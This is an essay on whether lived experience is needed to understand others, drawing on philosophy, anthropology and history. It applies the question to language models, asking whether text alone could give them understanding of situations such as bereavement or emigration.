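# Can an artificial system understand a situation it has not lived through?

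## What the claim says, and three things it could mean

People often say that nobody can understand certain situations, such as old age, war, bereavement or life in a foreign country, without having been through them. They usually mean that reading and listening, however patient, leave something out. The outsider lacks lived experience, which means having been through a situation oneself, over time and with its consequences, rather than having learned about it. The view is far older than computers, but it now bears on artificial systems that converse in ordinary language. These systems answer questions from old people, widows and emigrants, but they have never grown old, lost a spouse or moved abroad. If the view is right, they may lack an understanding that people can have, and perhaps some of the judgement that comes with it. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "understand"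 means.

A man in his seventies had just moved with his wife to South Africa after forty years in Austria. When his child phoned to ask how he was doing, he laughed and asked how the child could possibly understand that, when he was an old man who had just moved to Africa. The child thought he had a point.

His remark could mean at least three things:

- (a) Only someone with the experience can know what the situation is like, that is, how it feels to the person in it.
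- (b) Only someone with the experience can describe correctly what the person thinks, feels and faces.
- (c) Only someone with the experience can judge well what to do in it.

A person can understand the father's situation in one of these senses without understanding it in the others. Suppose a thirty-year-old social worker who has never lived outside Cape Town visits him. She might work out that he sleeps badly, misses his old doctor more than his old friends and worries about driving on the left, and she might sensibly advise him to find a doctor before he looks for a bigger flat. She would have described him correctly and judged well with, at best, a thin idea of how the move feels. Now suppose an old friend calls who made the same move at the same age and was wretched for a year. She knows what it was like, at least for her. She can't tell how he feels from his laugh on the telephone,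 which fits either state. If she assumes he is wretched too when he is in fact having a wonderful time, she has described him wrongly, and her advice to go home would be bad. Someone else could read his mood perfectly and still give him poor advice about his pension.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Claim (b), about correct description, is the easiest to test. Researchers could ask outsiders to describe the father's state and compare their descriptions with his own. With enough fathers and outsiders, they could see whether outsiders who have emigrated give accounts closer to the fathers' own. For claim (c), about judgement, somebody has to say what good judgement would have been. Researchers could put the same decision to advisers with and without the experience, then look at how things turned out, or at what the father thinks of the advice a year later. Luck affects outcomes,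 so they would need many cases. Claim (a) is the hardest to test, because no observer can directly compare the father's feeling with the child's idea of it. Researchers can test it only indirectly, by asking people to predict how a situation will feel and asking them again once they are in it. If people regularly report that it felt unlike anything they had imagined, that counts in favour of (a) for human beings. Running such a test on a machine would presuppose that the machine can feel something, which is itself disputed.

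According to all three claims, experience is necessary, which is much stronger than saying it helps. One outsider who reliably gets people right would refute the necessity in (b), even if most outsiders do worse than most insiders. But an outsider's failure proves little, since she may have rushed or not been told the relevant facts.

The claim also depends on what counts as the same experience. Silke Hoppe (2017) reviews the scholarly debate over this in *A Sorrow Shared is a Sorrow Halved*, a study of Dutch families living with dementia. She cites Kirmayer, a writer on illness and empathy, for the point that someone who has had headaches does not necessarily understand chronic headaches, and that two people with the same illness may experience it very differently because of their age, sex, education or money. In the emigrant's case, the child might need to have moved country, to have moved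 when old, or to have moved to South Africa when old after four decades somewhere else. The stricter the requirement, the fewer people meet it, and under the strictest only the father could understand himself. A version of the claim strict enough to rule out every machine on these grounds would also rule out nearly every human being. A looser version has to specify how much likeness is enough, and in which respects.

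### Rosaldo and the rage in grief

*Grief and a Headhunter's Rage* (1989) describes in unusual detail how the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo came to believe that he had needed an experience of his own to understand why Ilongot men hunted heads. Between 1967 and 1974, he and his wife Michelle, also an anthropologist, spent thirty months among the Ilongots, about 3,500 people who hunted and gardened in the hills northeast of Manila. Older men told him that rage, born of grief, drove them to cut off human heads, and that throwing away the victim's head let them throw away their anger. Rosaldo wrote down this brief answer but found it too thin to be the explanation.

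So Rosaldo looked for a deeper explanation. In 1974 he tried exchange theory on an older man called Insan, suggesting that the victim's death cancelled the death of a kinsman. Insan replied that he could imagine somebody thinking that, but Ilongots did not. The same year, a man lost a baby, the seventh of his children to die, and soon converted to evangelical Christianity. Rosaldo inferred that he expected the new religion to prevent more deaths in his family. An Ilongot friend snapped that Rosaldo had missed the point: martial law had put headhunting out of reach, and the man was looking for another way to bear his grief. Rosaldo published the friend's explanation in 1980.

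In October 1981 Michelle Rosaldo fell to her death from a mountain trail. When Renato Rosaldo found her body, he was enraged at her for falling and for abandoning him. He began to grasp what he calls the force of the Ilongots' statement only after that, some fourteen years after he first recorded it. He later wondered how he could have written such an apt passage in 1980 and failed to appreciate it. A radio retelling carried by Michigan Public (2017) compares his early efforts to define the Ilongot word *liget* to describing the colour blue without ever having seen it.

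The 1980 passage clearly separates (a) from (b). It gave a correct account of why the father converted, but its author later said that he had not yet known the weight of what he was describing. He learned of his two mistakes about what the Ilongots thought from an Ilongot, years before his wife died.

But the case also bears on (b). Rosaldo had heard the right explanation of headhunting many times and dismissed it, in part because nothing in his life allowed him to imagine such anger. On this reading, the experience changed which facts he was prepared to take seriously, without giving him any new ones. Someone who misjudges testimony in that way will sooner or later describe people wrongly. Testimony also helped prepare him for the experience. Rosaldo says that what the Ilongots had taught him about anger, together with his brother's death in 1970, let him recognise his own rage at once.

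One man's recollection is limited evidence. He was also fourteen years older by then and had spent much of that time thinking about the Ilongots, so his loss was not the only thing that had changed. He writes that his anger and theirs overlap only partly, like two circles. He had vivid fantasies about a life insurance agent who refused to accept that Michelle's death was related to her work, but he did not cut off the man's head. So he could learn from his own rage that grief can contain rage, but he could hardly learn from it why Ilongot men went on to kill.

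Rosaldo's answer to that last question is that nothing deeper explains the link. Robarchek and Robarchek (2005), in *Waorani Grief and the Witch-Killer's Rage*, disagree. They studied a similar complex of grief, rage and killing among the Waorani of Ecuador, and they argue that the rage arises when people define their experience through their culture's ideas of self and reality, and then act on those definitions. Comparing societies, the method the Robarcheks defend, might help someone choose between these two positions, but having been bereaved does not.

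As for judgement, Rosaldo wrote in his journal about six weeks after the death that he wished for "the Ilongot solution", and asked whether people who napalm villages can condemn it. He later said he wrote the entry in despair and rage. He understood the headhunters better then than he ever had, but it would be odd to conclude that this made him better placed to decide what anyone should do.

### Eyewitnesses and flesh-witnesses

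Rosaldo applied the claim to himself, but more often people who have been through something apply it to those who study it. In *Scholars, Eyewitnesses, and Flesh-witnesses of War*, the military historian Yuval Noah Harari (2009) described this as a clash of authorities and said he did not mean to declare either side superior. His test case is *All Quiet on the Western Front*, Erich Maria Remarque's novel about German soldiers in the First World War.

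Harari distinguishes two kinds of witness by the authority they claim. An eyewitness claims factual authority, saying that he observed events objectively and can report them. A flesh-witness claims experiential authority, saying that he underwent the thing in person. Scholars get on well with eyewitnesses, who supply data about a war and leave the scholars to process it. Flesh-witnesses are harder for scholars to deal with because they often deny that a scholar can understand the experience of war at all, and so claim a rival and higher authority.

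The same soldier's testimony can fall under both (a) and (b). If he reports that the shelling began at dawn, a historian can check this against dispatches and other soldiers' accounts, so a dispute about it belongs under (b). His account of what it was like to lie under the shelling belongs under (a), because a historian cannot use an archive to contradict it. The difficulty begins when he treats his authority on one matter as authority on another. A man does not learn from lying under the shells how many guns the enemy had or whether his generals should have called off the attack, although he may well learn things about frightened men that the generals ought to have known.

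The father on the telephone spoke as a flesh-witness, but a very recent one. He had been old for some time but had only just arrived in South Africa, so he could report little more than his child could about how an old man's life there goes over the years.

### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. It is neither an eyewitness nor a flesh-witness. The engineers start with an enormous collection of writing, including books, newspapers, scientific articles and internet forums, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast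 number of repetitions, the numbers encode many regularities in what people write, including what emigrants write about their first winter abroad and what widows write about their second year of widowhood. Developers usually then train the model to answer people, using examples of good answers, ratings of its answers and, increasingly, tasks where a program can check the result. When a user asks about moving abroad at seventy, the model produces its reply token by token from those numbers and the contents of the conversation. Many current systems can also process images and sound, and search for documents.

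Such a system therefore has more testimony, meaning what people say or write about their own experience, than any human could read. This testimony is mixed with much other text, such as novels by people who never left home, gerontologists' reports and advertisements for retirement villas. The child on the telephone had never been old in South Africa and so depended on testimony too. But the child had known the father for decades, and had presumably moved house, missed people and been tired. People who accept (a), (b) or (c) think this background provides something that more text could not. Their opponents think text may be enough, at least for (b) and (c).

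If a model says it knows how hard the first months of bereavement are, that is very weak evidence that it does. Bereaved people often write this, so we would expect a model trained on their writing to say it fluently and in the first person, whether or not it knows what anything is like.

### Empathy and how to measure it

"Empathy", like "understand", is an ambiguous word. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels, as when the child hears the laugh and concludes that the father is uneasy. Affective empathy is coming to feel some of what the other person feels, as when the child puts down the telephone uneasy as well. Empathic concern, which is distinct from both, is caring how the other person fares, whether or not one reads them correctly. Empathic accuracy measures how closely an observer's account of a person's thoughts and feelings matches that person's own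 report. In a typical experiment, researchers film someone in conversation, then have that person watch the film and note what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. An observer guesses what the person thought or felt at those moments, and judges score the guesses against the notes.

Empathic accuracy bears directly on (b), and researchers can measure it in both people and machines. Affective empathy looks closer to (a), but a person can feel something strongly and still feel the wrong thing. A daughter whose father is alone in a strange city may imagine herself there and feel dread while he is enjoying himself. Hoppe cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's complaint that his colleagues had too often projected their own thoughts and feelings onto the people they studied, and Throop's observation that a similar experience helps understanding in some situations and impedes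 it in others. Halpern, who writes on empathy in medicine, thinks empathy takes both emotional resonance and imagination. She compares resonance to stage lighting, which can attune people to a common theme but cannot give them another person's complicated point of view.

Scholars in this literature also disagree about whether an empathiser must have had the same experience. Fainzang thinks an anthropologist who has never been an alcoholic can still reconstruct what alcoholism is for those who have it. Wikan agrees that the same experience is unnecessary, but says the empathiser must regularly take part in the other person's world, which a reader of texts does not obviously do.

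In another complicating case from Hoppe's interviews, a Dutchman named Klaas was diagnosed with dementia at 57. His wife Franka dressed him in a suit, took him to the hairdresser and cleaned up after his messy eating, and people in their village remarked on how well he looked and told her not to make such a fuss. Their daughter Thamara found that her friends didn't understand either, but that her colleagues on a psychogeriatric ward, who regularly dealt with dementia, knew what it meant. The villagers may have failed to understand because they had never cared for a husband with dementia, but by the family's account, the only one Hoppe heard, Franka had also hidden nearly everything that would have shown them how ill he was. People with something to protect also hide such information when they fill in a researcher's form or write the accounts on which developers train language models.

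## Philosophical arguments that only experience teaches, and the replies

The villagers who misjudged Klaas's illness lacked facts that Franka could have given them. Philosophers have mostly argued about a harder case, in which the outsider has been told every fact that can be told and still seems to be missing something. The two most quoted examples, a bat and a scientist called Mary, come from a dispute about whether the mind is physical, so any conclusion drawn from them about understanding other people needs a separate argument.

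### Nagel's bat

Most bats find their way by sonar, giving out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, used them to argue that some facts about experience are open only to those who can take up a particular point of view. A creature has conscious experience, on his definition, if there is something it is like to be that creature. The part of his argument that bears on (a) runs as follows:

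1. People imagine unfamiliar experiences out of material from their own.
2. Bat sonar works unlike any human sense, and there is no reason to suppose that it feels like anything people can experience or imagine.
3. So people can form no more than a schematic idea of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel thinks that trying harder to imagine being a bat does not help. He can imagine having webbed arms, poor eyesight and a mouthful of insects, and spending the day upside down in an attic, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Our schematic idea of a bat's experience does have some content, since we believe bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust.

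Nagel says the problem also arises between people, and gives the example of someone deaf and blind from birth. But he thinks a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, not something private to its owner, and that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. In a footnote he describes the distance between oneself and others as a continuum. Blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar. He adds that even two human beings understand each other's experience only partially.

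The footnote makes (a) a matter of degree. The emigrant's child has the same senses and much the same emotions as the father, and has shared decades of life with him. Nagel's argument gives some reason to expect the child's idea of the father's new life to be incomplete, but no reason to think the child can have no idea of it.

Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings incapable of having them. One might start by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel saw little use in comparisons such as likening red to the sound of a trumpet, and he expected the attempt to reach a limit eventually. The structure of perception might be easier to convey. For example, a blind person can learn that orange looks closer to red than to green without having seen any of these colors.

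### Mary and the colour red

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, because he sees two colours where everybody else sees one. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain, Jackson argued, without learning what the extra colour is like. His second example became far better known. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned from black-and-white books and television every physical fact about colour vision. Then somebody lets her out. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument like this:

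1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since her first sight of red teaches her something new about them.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

Jackson was attacking physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical, but claim (a) needs only his second premise. He insisted that this premise concerns other people's experiences. Unsurprisingly, Mary could not have known about her own experience of red before she had it. But Jackson says that when she sees a ripe tomato, she realises how impoverished her idea of other people's mental lives had been.

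David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Mary is then rather like someone who has read everything about bicycles and finally learns to ride one. Lewis's own example was Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, he states his opponents' case that no amount of scientific information will tell you what Vegemite tastes like. You have to taste it, unless somebody artificially produces the same experience in you, or counterfeit traces of it. So even on the opponents' view, you learn by being in the state, however you came to be in it. Someone could in principle know what grief feels like without having lost anybody. Even if the argument succeeds, then, it does not show that knowing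 what an experience is like requires having lived through the situation that usually causes it.

Jackson answered Lewis by extending the story so that Mary has heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she begins to wonder whether she really knows more about other people's experiences or is generalising wildly from one case. Jackson argued that her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must be worrying about something else, which he took to be a fact about other people. He admitted that he had no proof. Philosophers still disagree about what Lewis's view was. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks that almost everybody has misread Lewis as excluding factual knowledge altogether. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* discusses the objection that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is so, and suggests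 that Lewis could answer it.

Jackson later changed his mind, accepting in *Postscript on Qualia* that someone could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical world, although it seems otherwise. This is little help to an actual outsider, who never has that much information. Werner (2023) points out in *Tell me, how does it feel?* that even philosophers who deny that the all-knowing Mary learns anything can accept that ordinary people learn something from a new kind of experience. So for simple sensations such as colours and tastes, (a) is plausible whether or not Mary learns anything.

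The dispute matters more for (b). If Lewis is right, an outsider can lack the ability without missing any fact about the person she describes, whereas if Jackson's original argument was right, the outsider's description leaves out something true. Even then, it would be hard to find a mistake in what Mary says. She knows exactly how light from the sky leads people to say that it is blue, so she could predict everything they would say about it and would do better than anyone alive on a test of empathic accuracy. In 1982 Jackson defended the possibility that the qualities she was missing have no effect on the physical world.

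### Paul on choices nobody can foresee

Colours are simple, and nobody's life turns on whether to see one. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul extended the argument to experiences that can change a life, such as having a first child:

1. To choose rationally in the way decision theory describes, a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the option with the highest total.
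2. When she is deciding whether to have a child, the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it will be like for her.
3. She cannot know what it will be like until she has become a parent.
4. So she cannot give that outcome a value.
5. So she cannot choose rationally in this way, if she means to decide by what the outcome will be like.

Paul adds that parenthood may change what the person cares about, so even a perfect forecast would leave her unsure whether her present or future preferences should count. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

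If the argument works, it takes us from (a) to a version of (c), because someone who doesn't know how an experience feels can't make a good decision about it. This version covers only people who are deciding about their own future by how it will feel to them. The argument doesn't show that parents give better advice about having children. On Paul's account, becoming a parent may have changed a woman's preferences, so when she tells a childless friend that it was worth it, she may be applying a standard that the friend doesn't hold and might never hold.

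The step from 3 to 4 looks weakest. Richard Pettigrew has replied that someone who doesn't know what an outcome will be like is uncertain about its value, and that decision theory has a standard way to handle uncertainty. Suppose the father, still in Austria, had learned how similar emigrants fared. He might have given himself a 70% chance of loving South Africa, which he would value at 60, and a 30% chance of hating it, which he would value at −40. The expected value of going is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30. If he values staying at 20, he should go, and he has worked this out without knowing what either life in South Africa would be like.

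Paul objects that someone who chooses in this way replaces her own view of her future with other people's reports. That may be an unattractive way to decide whether to have a child, but it does not seem irrational. In practice, it is difficult to find people who are similar enough. Emigrants who hated their new country may have gone home before anyone asked them, and a sociable man may learn little from the average of a group that includes many solitary people.

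### Building up a feeling from familiar ones

Other philosophers reject Paul's third premise. Amy Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, argues that skilled imaginers can learn what some experiences are like without having them, by adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had, which she calls imaginative scaffolding. Nagel had considered the same operations and thought they would not show him what it is like to be a bat. Both may be right, because an unfamiliar human experience usually has familiar parts and a bat's experience of sonar may have none. Kind accepts that scaffolding fails for experiences without parts, so it would not have helped Mary learn what seeing red is like.

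Werner, who adopts Kind's proposal, sorts the examples by complexity. Seeing red is a single state. When Mary leaves the room, she also feels thrilled, surprised and deeply moved, and if she has felt all of these before, the colour is the only part she could not have imagined. Being a soldier is a series of many such mixtures over years, and Werner argues that the series as a whole has no additional feel. If so, nobody knows what it is like to be a soldier in the way that people know what it is like to see red. Even soldiers know only what some moments of it were like for them.

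This is a problem for people who have had an experience as well as for those who have not. Werner imagines a man called Jack who also leaves a black-and-white room for the first time. If Jack is frightened where Mary was delighted, her experience has not taught her what it is like for him, although people would describe both experiences in the same words. Similarly, a widow may not know what being widowed is like for another widow if one had a happy marriage and the other did not.

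Vendrell Ferran, in *Can we empathize with emotions that we have never felt?*, gives the most detailed account of how scaffolding might work for emotions. She distinguishes a strong constraint on imagination, that people can imagine only the exact feelings they have had, from a weak one, that they need only have felt something related. She accepts the weak constraint. To empathise with a medieval troubadour's courtly love, for example, someone would learn about it until they recognised elements of love, humility and admiration, recall how those felt, and then combine them or alter their intensity. They must also imagine being the troubadour, with his history and values, because imagining themselves in his place would only give them their own reaction to his situation. The resulting emotion is fainter than a real one and motivates people less, so that imagined fear, for instance, does not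 make anyone run away.

On this account, to pick the right ingredients, the person must see that her own feeling resembles one she has never had, but she knows only one of the two feelings. Vendrell Ferran answers that the other person's descriptions, including metaphors, can suggest the likeness. That seems right, but it makes the result depend on how well people describe their feelings, and the imaginer can't check it against her own experience. Vendrell Ferran concedes that the process can go wrong. She also allows a good deal of error. If someone imagines another's existential despair as anxiety combined with feeling bad, she still counts this as empathy, though inaccurate.

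Vendrell Ferran also discusses a deeper objection. Social position and history may have shaped even a person's familiar feelings, so that what a woman in the twenty-first century calls humility differs from what a troubadour called humility. The familiar feelings she combines to imagine his experience would then be wrong from the start. Vendrell Ferran does not deny this, but replies that empathy comes in degrees and that testimony and fiction can improve it. She confines her account to particular emotions and leaves out long conditions such as terminal illness, partly because an outsider may not know which of the many feelings involved matter most. Growing old abroad is also a long condition. The father's child could perhaps combine familiar feelings to imagine his loneliness on his first Sunday in Cape Town, but would need him to say whether Sundays were the hard part of living there.

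### What testimony and novels can pass on

To assemble an unfamiliar feeling from parts, outsiders must be told which parts to use, and philosophers dispute whether telling can ever be enough. In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2024) describes a tension between two plausible ideas: that knowing what an experience is like requires having had it, and that it requires knowing an answer to the question of what it is like. The two ideas are in tension because people can usually pass answers on to others.

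Werner points out that people who ask what something is like often want ordinary information. A teacher asked this about the pandemic might reply that her school was not equipped for online lessons, or that she was nervous and worried about her pupils' exams. A listener can learn both facts from her without special difficulty. How the nervousness felt is harder to convey, but Werner thinks testimony can help even there, because a listener who has been nervous, worried and overworked can combine those experiences as the teacher directs. Paul denies that descriptions can do this for experiences such as parenthood.

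Novels pose a further problem because a novelist can invent feelings that no one has had. Werner concludes that fiction can teach readers what an experience could be like but is not a reliable source on what real people's experiences are like. By that reasoning, a reader of *All Quiet on the Western Front* can learn how a man might feel under shelling, but needs letters, diaries or interviews to find out whether men did feel that way.

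Some experiences may include something that no reader has felt. Werner allows that a battlefield might provoke a kind of fear that nothing in peacetime does. Petraschka and Werner write in *Empathic Understanding* that Anja Berninger, who discusses Holocaust testimony, thinks readers have strong reasons to expect that they will not understand what the experience was like. She also argues that this failure can help produce a different, more broadly historical kind of understanding.

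### Whether one must be Caesar to understand Caesar

Historians can't interview most of the people they study, so they have argued about (b) for longer than psychologists have. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, writing around 1910, gave re-living (*Nacherleben*) a central place in the study of human affairs. One can reconstruct his argument in four steps:

1. To understand a letter, a law or a deed, one must grasp the mental life that it expresses.
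2. The fullest way to grasp this is to re-live it, following the course of the other person's experience in oneself.
3. Interpreters can re-live only what their own mental lives give them the means to re-live.
4. So an interpreter's own mental life sets a limit to what she can fully understand.

Dilthey did not conclude from this that interpreters must have been through the same things, though it sounds like support for (b). He wrote that he, like most people of his day, had little chance of experiencing intense religious states. But when he read Luther's letters and the records of the religious disputes, he could re-live a religious upheaval far more violent than anything he had known. He thought one benefit of history was that it freed people from the narrowness of their own lives.

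Max Weber went further in the opening pages of *Economy and Society* (1922), where he repeated the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". Re-living makes an interpretation more vivid and certain, he wrote, but interpretation is possible without it. People prone to ambition, anger or jealousy will more easily understand a man driven by them, but others can still work out what he wanted, what he believed and where his passions led him away from his interests. Historians often explain Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon by his fear of prosecution if he gave up his command, and they can test that explanation against letters of the time without having been in his position.

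Weber also held that even the most convincing interpretation is only a hypothesis until somebody checks it against what happened. This is a problem for Dilthey, since re-living Luther's upheaval would be just as vivid if Luther had felt something else. Rosaldo, by contrast, could check his interpretation with Insan, who told him it was wrong.

### Simulation, and empathy without it

A modern relative of Dilthey's view appears in the philosophy of mind. Simulation theorists hold that one person understands another by using her own mind as a model, producing in herself, at least in imagination, the state that the other is in. Their rivals, who defend what philosophers call the theory theory, hold that she infers the other's state from general knowledge of how people work. Petraschka and Werner show how simulation leads to a version of (b) when one combines it with two further claims:

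1. To empathise with someone, one must produce in oneself an emotion of the same type as his.
2. One can produce an emotion of a given type only if one has had an emotion of that type before.
3. So one cannot empathise with an emotion of a type one has never had.

Vendrell Ferran denies the second premise and weakens the first by requiring only similarity. Even if both premises hold, it is hard to reach a correct description by simulation alone. Petraschka and Werner use the example of a student about to sit an oral exam. An observer can simulate being nervous or being confident, but she cannot tell from the simulations which he feels, so she needs to know something about him. She also risks assuming that he would react as she would. They add that it is unclear how knowing what a state feels like helps to explain why another person is in it or why he acts as he does.

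Ratcliffe, in *Empathy without Simulation*, rejects the first premise. Drawing on what doctors and psychotherapists write about their work, he argues that empathy begins with openness to how another person's experience may differ from one's own. People ordinarily assume that others see buses, chairs and shops much as they do, and an empathic listener suspends such assumptions where they might be false. She then asks questions and revises her idea of the person as he answers. Ratcliffe compares this with looking at a painting while a guide explains it. The visitor starts to see things she had missed, although she never has the painter's experience.

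Ratcliffe thinks simulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy. Some psychiatric patients feel that other people are dead or have no inner life. A therapist who reproduced that state in herself would lose the ability to empathise with anyone, including the patient, yet therapists seem able to empathise with such patients. To show that simulation is not sufficient, Ratcliffe describes a man who lost a parent some years ago and tells a woman who has just lost one, "I know just how you feel." She feels that he has not understood her at all, perhaps because he is treating her grief as another case of a familiar type, or because he is describing his own.

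Ratcliffe says that a person often could not have empathised with someone's experience without having had one much like it. His argument therefore counts against the necessity in (b) but leaves open that experience helps a great deal. It has two weaknesses as evidence about correct description. First, some of his cases show that patients felt understood, and people can feel understood by someone who has misread them. Second, the method requires a person who can reply, so it would have helped the child on the telephone more than it would help anyone trying to understand Caesar.

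### What social position teaches

Standpoint theory gives a political version of (b). It grew out of the Marxist idea that workers could see how capitalism operates better than owners could, and the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted it to the position of women in 1983. The versions differ, but most share an argument along these lines:

1. People's position in society affects what they have to do each day, and so which facts they come across.
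2. People with little power must learn how the powerful think and behave, because their living or safety depends on it, while the powerful can afford to remain ignorant of them.
3. The accepted explanations of how society works tend to suit the powerful, and those whom the explanations fit badly have more reason to question them.
4. So people with little power are better placed to understand some things, above all how power works.

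The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white American households. They saw up close, as outsiders, how their employers lived.

This supports (b) for knowledge of what it takes to live under other people's power, but Collins's example also contains evidence against (b). The servant had never been a rich white employer. If she understood the family she worked for, perhaps better than they understood themselves, she had come to understand a life she had not led, by watching it closely for years with good reason to get it right.

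Many defenders of standpoint theory, including the philosopher Alison Wylie, hold that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their circumstances, often together with others, and that knowledge does not come automatically with a social position. This requirement helps answer the objection that people in the same position disagree. Critics have also asked how women could share one standpoint when rich and poor women encounter different facts, and whose view should prevail when two disadvantaged groups disagree. Lidal Dror (2023) grants that oppressed people often know more about oppression, but attributes this to their greater exposure to it and stronger motive to understand it, both of which others could in principle acquire. If he is right, social position makes some knowledge much easier to get but is not required for it, so it still matters a great deal whom one asks.

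### Aristotle on why the young are not wise

Aristotle's argument in book six of the *Nicomachean Ethics* concerns (c) directly. He is writing about practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what matters in a particular case and to act well on it. He observes that young people become excellent at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody thinks they become practically wise, and he explains the difference:

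1. Practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general truths.
2. People become familiar with particulars through experience.
3. Experience takes a long time, and the young have not had that time.
4. So the young are not practically wise.

The argument does not apply to mathematics, because mathematical objects are abstract and a clever boy can grasp them without having seen much of the world. On other subjects, Aristotle says, the young may repeat the right words without conviction. To show the value of knowing particulars, he argues that someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy.

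The text does not say that one must have been through a situation to judge well in it. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses medicine to explain experience. A person has experience when he remembers that a certain remedy helped Callias with a certain illness, and that it helped Socrates and many others too. He has seen the illness many times in other people, and nothing suggests that he must have had it himself.

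Plato had raised this question in the *Republic*, and gave different answers for doctors and judges. He has Socrates say that the best doctors would have suffered every illness themselves as well as seen many sick people. A judge, however, should not have been unjust. He should be old, and should have learned what injustice is late in life, by studying it for a long time in other people, because someone who has practised it himself becomes suspicious and fails to recognise honesty.

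Long acquaintance with many cases therefore seems to meet the requirement about particulars. But Aristotle holds that practical wisdom also requires good character, and that people become just or brave by doing just or brave things, which takes years of acting and being corrected. At the end of the *Ethics* he adds that nobody becomes a doctor by reading medical treatises, and that collections of treatments are useful only to people with experience. So his argument supports a weaker version of (c), that good judgement requires a long life of making one's own decisions, even if it doesn't require having lived through the particular situation.

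Aristotle also says that the inexperienced can partly make up for their lack of experience. They should listen to experienced and older people, even when those people cannot prove what they say, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. The thirty-year-old social worker might ask a colleague who had helped elderly immigrants for thirty years whether the father should look for a doctor or a flat first. On Aristotle's account, the colleague could be a good person to ask even if she had never left Cape Town, as long as she had noticed how her earlier advice turned out. The father had the years of experience Aristotle asks for, but they had taught him the particulars of Austria.

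## Arguments about what a machine would need

A language model has not lived a life. People who think this prevents it from understanding a situation disagree about what it lacks. They variously propose feelings, something to lose, a body that connects its words to things, and a life that unfolds over years and can't be repeated. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a driverless car connects red lights to stopping through its cameras and brakes, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings.

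### Grounding through a body

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the same rules as a program would do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

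Searle did not think that giving a machine a body would help it understand. If the computer were put inside a robot with a camera and motorised limbs, he argued, the camera would only send more symbols into the room. As the man in the room, he could process those too without knowing where they came from. Other critics said that the man is only one component, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still not understand a word. His critics think he would then contain a second system that did understand, and the two sides still largely disagree.

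The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was more hopeful about sensors. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compared the computer's position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more meaningless characters. He argued that some words must connect to something other than words. Kennington makes a similar point in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by asking his students what "red" means. They offer wavelengths or the cells of the eye, but a child can pick out red things without knowing about either.

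Harnad thought a word could get its meaning from other words, as long as those are ultimately connected to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. The meaning of "widowhood" might be built in the same way from "marriage", "death" and other words closer to the senses. This resembles Kind's scaffolding. So even if Harnad is right that a machine needs senses, it doesn't follow that it needs to have lived through the situations it talks about.

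Hubert Dreyfus thought a machine would need more than sensors. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that what makes something a chair depends on how human bodies bend and tire, and that people grasp this by having such bodies rather than by storing facts about them. He and his brother Stuart later described how learner drivers follow rules about when to change gear, while experienced drivers respond to the situation without consulting any rule. If this is right, people know much that they can't write down, and a system that learns from their writing will miss it.

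The best reply is that the writers had bodies, which affected what they wrote. If tired people sink into chairs in thousands of novels, nobody has to state that chairs suit tired people. A model that learns which words occur together could recover a good deal of the world's structure this way, much as Nagel's blind person can learn how colours are related. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) reject this in *Why machines do not understand*. They grant that language models encode relations such as synonymy and kinship, but say that text on a hard drive is a sequence of inert symbols, unlike the language that people use. That seems true, but it's also true of a widow's diary on a shelf, which informs a reader because of what the reader brings to it. The question is whether training has given the model anything comparable.

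Both sides have cited a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she was well informed and articulate, and had learned most of what she knew from books that people read to her. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took her as evidence that common sense does not depend on a body. Dreyfus answered that she had feelings and a body, with an inside and an outside, that others moved about. He was right that her case cannot stand in for a machine's. But it does show that people can learn far more from text than Dreyfus's examples of chairs and driving suggest, at least if they have some bodily experience to start from.

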